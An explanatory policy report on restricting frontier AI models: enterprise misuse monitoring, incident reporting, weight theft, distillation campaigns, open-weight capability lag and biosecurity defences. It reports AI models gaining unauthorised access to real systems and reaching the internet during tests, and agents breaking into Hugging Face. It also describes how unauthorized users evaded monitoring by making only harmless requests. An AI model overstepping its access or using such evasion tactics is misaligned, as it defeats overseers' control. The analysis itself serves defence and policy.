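Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system works through Anthropic's own platform and those of Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's to follow. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out that the system doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of large batches of requests, or sessions of the AI agents that Anthropic hosts. The last gap matters most because long chains of harmless-looking steps are most likely in agent sessions.

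It is also unclear how much the customer's reviewers can read. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, while Exame, citing the documentation, says the customer's staff can't directly read the protected safety records. Both could be right if the staff look up the conversations in their organisation's other logs. In that case, a hospital that kept no other logs would have nothing to check an alert against.

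OpenAI is testing a stricter approach that would hide customers' requests from the company even while its computers process them. Software would have to do any monitoring, without anyone at OpenAI seeing the text.

### Blocking at once or reviewing later

A classifier can stop a dangerous answer before anyone reads it, but it has to work quickly and from little information. A reviewer can consider the whole project, but only after the user has an answer that the developer can't take back. How much that delay matters depends on how long the user would need to do harm with the answer.

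Computer attacks can be very fast. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late to help the victim. Biological work is usually slower. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour, but the experiments would take far longer, and the laboratory would probably want more help along the way. A reviewer who read the application a week later could still cut off most of that help.

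This suggests blocking the few topics that could lead to an outbreak, even for most approved users, and letting vetted biologists work on the rest while someone reviews the records. In computer security, a developer needs to block more requests immediately, or at least limit which systems an approved user's agents can reach. Reviewing records later spares honest scientists most interruptions, but it protects people only if someone does the reviews.

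Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer has to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated firms that they now have to provide the staff for this. A large bank has people who can do it. A university's security office can recognise a stolen password but probably not a worrying change in a virology project. The university's biosafety officer would need to read those alerts, and small institutes might have to share a specialist.

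The arrangement works well when the danger is one employee or an intruder, because the institution wants to catch them too, but it works badly when the institution itself is the problem. The chikungunya research was meant for a military institute, and asking the institute to review its own alerts would have achieved nothing. Even a respectable university may hesitate to report a star professor if doing so could end access for everyone there. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse, but it may never learn of cases they don't report.

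The developer should therefore keep some way of checking. It could require an answer to every serious alert within a few days, and send an independent reviewer to read a sample of the conversations on the customer's premises, so the hospital's data would stay there. Anthropic keeps the power to act on what it can see, and a customer that repeatedly ignored serious alerts would be a good candidate for suspension.

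### Who hears of a suspected case

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the AI companies affected and with "government authorities", which it did not name. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. Anthropic did all this voluntarily. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Congressman Greg Casar as saying that the country is counting on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

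He is largely right about the reporting of suspicions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. But both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened or models that have escaped control, so neither clearly obliges a developer to report an alarming grant application.

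In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, voluntarily agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. All the members were American companies at the time, so the agreement did not cover foreign developers, whose models a suspended user might turn to.

Choosing which authority to report to is harder when the user is abroad. The police in the user's country could search a laboratory, while a developer can't. But if the research belongs to a state programme, a report to that state would only warn the programme that someone was watching. A report to a rival state could also endanger an innocent scientist, who may only have used a forbidden American product. The developer's own government is the most likely to hear about the case, and it has its own reasons to assume the worst about a rival's laboratories.

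Sharing suspicions with other developers can also harm legitimate researchers. A virologist whom one company suspends by mistake can now apply to another. If every company acts on the first one's suspicion, she loses access to all the best models at once, perhaps without learning why. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing what the account did rather than a judgment about its owner, and by telling each other when they clear someone.

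Without any sharing, though, a suspension may achieve little. The chikungunya platform was already built to use a competitor's model whenever Claude refused a request, so its users might hardly have noticed a ban. Some people don't need another provider. One China-based user in Anthropic's report, who was building electronic warfare software, ran a second model on their own network alongside Claude. Anthropic could close the Claude account but couldn't monitor or switch off the other model.

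## Keeping the restricted model from being copied

Vetting, limits and monitoring work only while people have to go through the developer to use the model. Anyone with a copy can ignore them, so a developer that restricts a model also has to stop people from copying it.

Keeping a model from being copied is harder than guarding a dangerous machine or material. If thieves take a centrifuge from a laboratory, the staff notice it's missing, the police know what to look for, and the thieves would need a factory to make more. A virus sample is a closer comparison, since a thief can grow more of it, but that takes skill and equipment. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. They can then duplicate the copy at almost no cost, and the developer can't recall any of the duplicates.

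Copying a frontier model costs far less than training one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. If the finished weights took up one terabyte, they would fit on a portable drive, and an internet connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in a little over two hours. A rival facing a $300 million training bill could spend $50 million on a theft and still save $250 million. Running the copy costs more than making it, because a frontier model needs many specialised chips. A lone criminal might not be able to use the file, but a government or a large company could.

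### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those the developer doesn't offer to anyone. As with an open-weight model, the thief can run it without the classifiers and remove its trained refusals. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the unrestricted version could then spread widely. The stolen copy doesn't get any later improvements.

Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer might notice the theft only from the large amount of data leaving its servers. Limiting how fast data can leave would make the theft slower and easier to spot. At one megabit per second, the one-terabyte file would take about three months to transfer. The developer can also keep the weights in fewer places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still store weights on researchers'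 laptops, but expects them to confine the weights increasingly to data centres.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. This is only moderately reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few signs, a state would have little reason to publish a model it had stolen, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet.

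Most discussion of how well companies guard their weights uses a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 RAND report. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels (SL), each by the attackers it should usually stop.

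| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The top two levels differ mainly in how high a priority the model is for the attacking state. *AI Integrity* (2026), which adapts the scale to tampering, requires SL4 to withstand routine attacks by many foreign intelligence agencies, and SL5 to withstand attacks by the most capable agencies when the model is a top priority for them.

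Companies don't publish the security level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about SL3 in 2026, which would not stop a determined state. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is roughly consistent with this estimate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. The same review describes Anthropic as vague about how much it will spend on these protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public commitment on security.

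Security Level 5 (SL5) is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) sets out what it would require, assuming attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach it.

If these estimates are right, today's security can probably stop most criminals from stealing a restricted model, but not a major power that decides to take it. A state would probably keep a stolen model for its own use, so the theft wouldn't immediately help a lone attacker. But keeping the model from others would then also depend on that state's security.

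### Getting in through a partner

An outsider can also use the model through someone who has permission. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had detected no breach outside the contractor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

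The group could use the model but didn't have the weights, so they couldn't retrain it and would lose access as soon as Anthropic closed the route. Until then, they had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. This seems to have worked, because they still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

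Monitoring for dangerous requests will miss unauthorized users who make only harmless ones. It would help to check whether an account's work fits the purpose for which the developer approved it. For example, an account that uses a scarce flaw-finding model to build websites probably doesn't belong to a security company. The developer could also give each employee of a contractor a separate permission that expires, so that knowing where the model is would not be enough to reach it.

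Stolen credentials can stay useful for weeks even when the thief attracts attention. In one of the criminal cases in its September report, Anthropic says attackers used one victim's stolen access key (the password a program uses to reach the model) for about three weeks and attacked other organisations with it.

Giving more hospitals and laboratories access to the model raises the risk of intrusion, because each one adds people and systems that could fail. Suppose, using a made-up rate for illustration, that every organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. This risk is tolerable if the developer finds each intrusion quickly, because an intruder who loses access is left without a copy of the model.

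Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides further evidence that a developer's security depends on other companies' systems. The company admits to "a failure of operational security" after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In three of the incidents, the models reached the internet because of a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company. Nobody stole a model in these cases.

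### Copying the answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another so that it gains some of the same abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distil a developer's model without permission by sending it a very large number of requests and saving the answers. The rival still needs chips and a model of its own to train, but it can skip much of the work of discovering how to improve that model.

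In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies. The table gives Anthropic's counts, which can't be used to rank the companies because they cover different periods.

| Company | Period (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
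| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
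| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |

This is cheap compared with training. If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million answers would cost about $6 million at Mythos 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens. Long programming tasks would raise the total and the cheaper models Alibaba was using would lower it, but it would probably still be a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

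An account used to copy a model may look normal on its own. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make. The developer can detect the campaign only by comparing accounts and finding that many of them share payment methods, act at the same times and send variations of the same request. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a separate campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

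Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the resellers that supply them can create more. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic therefore tries to trace the accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It also asks users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. In addition, it shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training a copy.

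These defences don't help when a rival buys conversations from someone else. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from ordinary users. Those users had asked questions for their own purposes, so there was no unusual pattern to find. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that such purchases make it hard to stop distillation entirely.

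### Abilities the service refuses to show

Distillation trains a student model on another model's answers, so the student can't learn how to attack a network from a model that refuses to explain it. But it can still learn from that model's ordinary programming work how to plan a long task, check its work and recover from mistakes. The student could then apply those skills to breaking into computers, and could learn the specialised facts from public sources.

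Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or computer security, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. The distilled model also doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation sound dangerous, and outsiders would need to see the experiments to judge how large the effect is.

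One case in the same report suggests that refusals give some protection against copying. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's computer security skills, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. If copying general reasoning had been enough, Zhipu could have collected Fable's harmless answers and ignored the refusals. Instead, its employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Protection against this kind of copying therefore depends on the weakest safeguards among all the models that are good enough to copy.

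Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos. Limited access also makes such attempts easier to detect, because millions of requests would stand out when so few organisations can use the model. But Fable has the same weights as Mythos and is open to the public. To measure how much this matters, Anthropic could distil one student model from Fable with its safeguards on and another from Mythos, then give both the same security tests. If the two did equally well, Fable's refusals of dangerous requests would be almost no obstacle to a distiller.

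### The accusations and the replies

The American government largely accepts the companies' account. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, committed the government to sharing intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report from that month. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and judges that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that export controls don't yet cover distillation.

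China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Chinese ministries also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. Tom's Hardware offers some support for this, citing a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. It adds that one could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic themselves of training on pirated books. These replies are partly fair as complaints about hypocrisy, but they don't show that the campaigns against Claude didn't happen.

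The agencies' advisory also has weaknesses. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although it dates R1 to early 2025 and both American models came out later that year. Later updates to V3 might explain part of this discrepancy, but the advisory also states that the copying ended in mid-2025. It also counts GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, among the models Moonshot distilled.

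The evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly good, because Anthropic gives detailed counts and describes how it traced the accounts. The evidence that Chinese models owe most of their ability to distillation is much weaker, because counting exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. Anthropic has argued since February that the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends in significant part on American models, and therefore doesn't show that controls on chip exports have failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

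### What security costs scientists

When developers keep a model's weights secret, scientists can't inspect and adapt it as freely as they could an open-weight model. If developers also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, researchers who study how it reaches its answers have even less to work with. Keeping the weights in a few well-guarded data centres may make the model unusable for hospitals that can't send patient records off-site and for field laboratories without a reliable connection.

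Measures against distillation also affect legitimate users. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent accounts used these routes most. As a result, genuine students and small research groups face more checks too.

The agencies' most worrying recommendation is that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that providers can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style or switch a suspect to a weaker model without telling the user. This makes sense against a company collecting training data, but scientists can look like distillers too. SecureBio's BioTIER test sends each model 5,420 requests on a narrow range of subjects. A virologist whose AI agent works through the night produces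 the round-the-clock use that the agencies treat as a warning sign.

A virologist who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. If the developer secretly gives her a worse answer, she may publish a result based on it, and colleagues who repeat her work with an account the developer doesn't suspect will get different results. Developers should therefore never secretly alter answers for researchers they have vetted. If a vetted researcher's account looks suspicious, they can ask its owner to explain, or suspend it openly.

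Distillation has also made other companies' services less reliable for research. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Anyone who tested Kimi through that service at the time may have received some of their answers from Claude. Scientists who downloaded Kimi's weights and ran the model themselves didn't have this problem, and they can still repeat their experiments on the same version.

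Developers of restricted models could offer part of that benefit by keeping retired versions running for approved researchers, perhaps for five years, and recording which version produced each answer. This would cost money and give developers more sets of weights to guard, but older models are usually less dangerous, and scientists could check one another's results.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect what the developer's staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders might obtain the techniques behind a model, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A rival with those techniques could build a similar model without copying the weights. A developer could reduce the risk by having its researchers publish less and talk less to colleagues elsewhere, but academic scientists would then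 lose one of their main ways to learn how these models work.

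## Working out how long a restriction lasts

A restriction can end even if nobody steals or copies the model, because another developer may build one that is just as capable and publish its weights. The first developer may be unable to prevent this even if it makes no mistakes.

The lag is the time between a restricted model first showing an ability and an unrestricted model matching it. Defenders can use the lag to repair software or prepare for an outbreak. If they do nothing, the restriction mostly postpones the harm, and scientists lose months of research for very little benefit.

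A restriction can last after a second company catches up if that company restricts its model too. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outperformed Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only three months earlier. But OpenAI reserved its strongest security features for approved users, so the public gained much less than it would have from an open-weight model.

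### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and looking up when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level.

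The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a considerable difference in ability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a separate study of computer security published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them.

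Several other measurements are available. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on general ability. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 computer security tasks, according to The Decoder. The newest figure is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports on Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier results, as well as one from an unusual test of reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

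| Ability | Measured by | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | AISI, from outside data | December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Computer security, models of January to September 2025 | AISI | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
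| Computer security | Lyptus Research | 2026 | About 5.7 months |
| Computer security, models of 2026 | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Computer security | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag for computer security shrank between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range, and Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. The teams used different tests, so small differences between their estimates mean little. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. AISI's method makes the lag look longer, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

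Lyptus Research also found that the length of task the best models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, and no comparable measurement for biology appears to be public. The lag in biology could be shorter if most of the relevant knowledge is already in published papers, or longer if developers of open-weight models leave dangerous material out of the training data. Testers could estimate the lag better by giving every new open-weight model the same virology test and publishing only the total score. Until someone does, a developer that restricts a model because of its biology capabilities shouldn't plan around a lag of four to seven months.

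Publishing a model file also doesn't give everyone its abilities at once, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. But this obstacle is short-lived. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year of their release.

### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched it between 7 August and 7 November.

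AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network is one way to check. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The simulated networks had no defenders, but the results can still be used to compare models fairly.

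GLM-5.2 fell far short of this. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model in computer security at its release. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

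GLM-5.3 is harder to place. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months before. Counting back from 23 October gives late March to late April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release instead gives an earlier period, when the best closed models were weaker. Either way, a combined score can't show whether the model would finish AISI's simulated attack. As of November 2026, no open-weight model appears to have done so in a published test.

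The restriction therefore seems to have outlasted the range that AISI's figures suggest, at least for the model's most advanced ability. AISI had said that its figures might not hold for Mythos Preview because the model was such a large jump. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of computer security tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If Mythos Preview was one doubling ahead of this trend, open-weight models that keep to the trend would need an extra 4.7 months to catch up, which would move the expected date to between late December 2026 and late March 2027. The single doubling is an assumption, because Mythos Preview did too well on AISI's tests for anyone to measure how far ahead it was.

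Some of the model's abilities have spread much sooner. In April, the security company AISLE gave eight models, including small open-weight ones, the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found it (The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*). Their task was much easier than Mythos Preview's, because AISLE had already selected the right piece of code. Results on a second flaw varied widely, and one model classified the faulty code as safe.

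By July, GLM-5.2 could find one common type of flaw slightly better than a coding tool running Anthropic's models, at about 17 cents per flaw, according to tests by the security company Semgrep. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser when given the published fix. Attackers could therefore get help finding common flaws within about three months of Mythos Preview's announcement, and help with some real attacks within seven, but they still seem unable to get a model that can take over a whole network by itself.

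### Many developers deciding separately

The lag also depends on how many developers can build such a model and how likely each is to publish it. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

| Situation | Chance that nobody publishes |
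|---|---|
| Ten developers, each 10% likely to publish | 35% |
| One of the ten commits never to publish | 39% |
| All ten halve their likelihood to 5% | 60% |
| One of the ten always publishes | 0% |
| The ten decide together, and publishing needs six votes | Over 99.9% |

One developer's restraint raises the chance by only four percentage points, while a modest change by all ten raises it by 25 points. A company that gives up customers to be careful therefore achieves little on its own, which is a good reason for developers to act together.

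*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem for a group in which everyone means well and any member can act alone. Each member judges whether acting would do more good than harm, and some will overestimate the good. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, so the group acts more often than it should. In the example above, the 10% could be each developer's chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful release is safe. If publishing took six votes out of ten, at least six developers would have to make that mistake, which has a chance of about one in 7,000.

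Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same test results and watch each other. A developer that expects a rival to publish next month has little reason to wait. A serious attack with an open-weight model could make them all more cautious at once. If they always made the same choice, the chance that nobody publishes would be 90% instead of 35%. The example also leaves out time. If the 10% is a yearly figure, the chance that nobody publishes falls from 35% over one year to about 12% over two.

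The row with a developer that always publishes is closest to the present situation, because several Chinese companies routinely release the weights of their best models. Other developers' caution can then delay an ability's spread only until one of these companies catches up. These companies might also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, and if others did the same with their strongest models, the lag would grow.

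### The case for publishing the weights

Open-weight models give scientists advantages that no vetting programme can fully provide. A virologist can keep the same version for years and retrain it without sending patients' records to a company, and her colleagues can repeat her work on it. AISI lists most of these benefits, and some of its safety research requires access to a model's weights.

A scientist using downloaded weights also doesn't need anyone's approval, and a university in Kenya can download the same weights as one in Boston. When the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its best models from everyone, a laboratory with downloaded weights could have carried on working.

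Open-weight models are often cheaper too. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. On a set of shorter tasks that both models always solved, the average cost was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. An attacker saves as much as a scientist does, but there are far more scientists.

Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Small companies that no vetting programme would invite can download the same model.

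Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. The hospital may have hundreds of machines to update without interrupting treatment, while the gang needs only one the hospital has missed. Defenders therefore benefit most from a model they get before attackers do. That is a reason to give many more defenders, including small hospitals, early vetted access, which doesn't require publishing the weights on the same day.

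Another argument for publishing is that it often adds little danger. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding a new one denies scientists a useful tool and doesn't hinder attackers. This seems right, and it applies to the great majority of releases. It doesn't apply to the first open-weight model to cross a capability threshold, and once that model is out, developers can use the same argument to justify releasing every later model that crosses it.

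A developer can reverse a decision to withhold that first model's weights, but not a decision to publish them. Advocates of open weights can fairly answer that a month's delay to medical research is also irreversible for a patient who dies in that month. The right choice then depends on how many lives the research would have saved and how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can estimate either well. Waiting a few months makes most sense when defenders have a specific job to finish in that time, such as repairing the flaws the model has found.

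### Safeguards in a published model

If developers could build lasting safeguards into a model's weights, they could publish it without giving up safety. Trained refusals don't last, because users can remove them with further training, and the safeguards in the open-weight models that AISI tested were barely an obstacle. Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI both develop attacks and carry them out. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that the refusals will disappear, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

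Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because teaching a model new material is harder than removing a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

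The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it with the question, and someone with more data and computing power could train them for longer than the researchers did. The models were also tiny compared with frontier models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it had learned. Filtering is unlikely to work well in computer security, where the knowledge that helps an attacker is mostly ordinary programming skill.

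In biology, though, filtering could give most scientists the benefits of open weights. A developer could publish a model trained without the most dangerous material and keep the full version for vetted laboratories. Cancer researchers would lose very little. The virologist would still need approval for the questions closest to her work, but she could do the rest on a model that nobody can take away. The developer would have to pay to train two models and, before publishing the filtered one, test how much of the missing knowledge an expert could restore.

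### Repairing software before the delay ends

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used the delay to look for flaws and repair them. How much of this work gets done depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. As an invented example, suppose defenders have 3,000 serious flaws to repair and can repair 450 a month. After four months 1,200 would remain, and after seven months none would. Since nobody knows in advance how long the delay will last, defenders should start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

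A software fix protects people only once it is installed on their computers, and publishing it can temporarily increase their risk. Software companies often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. Anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, but turning that into an attack used to take an expert a lot of time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that GLM-5.3 did this without human help in a test on isolated computers, producing working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome, but they expect such attacks to become more common as open-weight models improve.

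Software companies can respond by delivering the update as soon as they publish the code, or by keeping the corrected code private until the update is ready. Hospitals and factories often have machines that nobody can update quickly, but they can disconnect these machines from the internet or limit which other systems can connect to them. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, so they remain useful after the restriction ends.

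### Preparing for biological threats

Medical defences take longer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisations of fully tested vaccines. A lag of four to seven months would be too short to develop and test a vaccine, and nobody can make one for a virus that doesn't exist yet. Governments can use the time for measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling good masks, improving the air in public buildings and looking for unfamiliar viruses in sewage. These would still be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear, because natural outbreaks will continue.

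Checks on DNA orders can stop an attacker earlier. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and, if they find a match, check who the customer is and why they want it. Someone with perfect instructions from an open-weight model still has to get the material. The virologist regularly orders pieces of dangerous viruses for her work, so the seller needs much the same information about her as an AI developer does. A laboratory that has passed one check could reuse the evidence for the other.

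The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026 to deter bioterrorism. Biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The effectiveness of any such rule depends on how many sellers it covers, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't check orders for harmful sequences. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA also need a check, or buyers can avoid the sellers. Inspectors can find out how well the system works by placing test orders. Screening is weakest against harmful sequences newly designed by an AI model, which may not resemble anything on the list of known dangerous sequences.

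*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) covers three dangers: new designs, AI that makes it easier for someone to acquire a biological weapon, and AI that helps them get around controls on materials. The report concentrates on events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. It proposes nine measures to detect, disrupt or deter an attack at different stages because, as lead author Steph Guerra explains, "no single intervention is going to be bulletproof".

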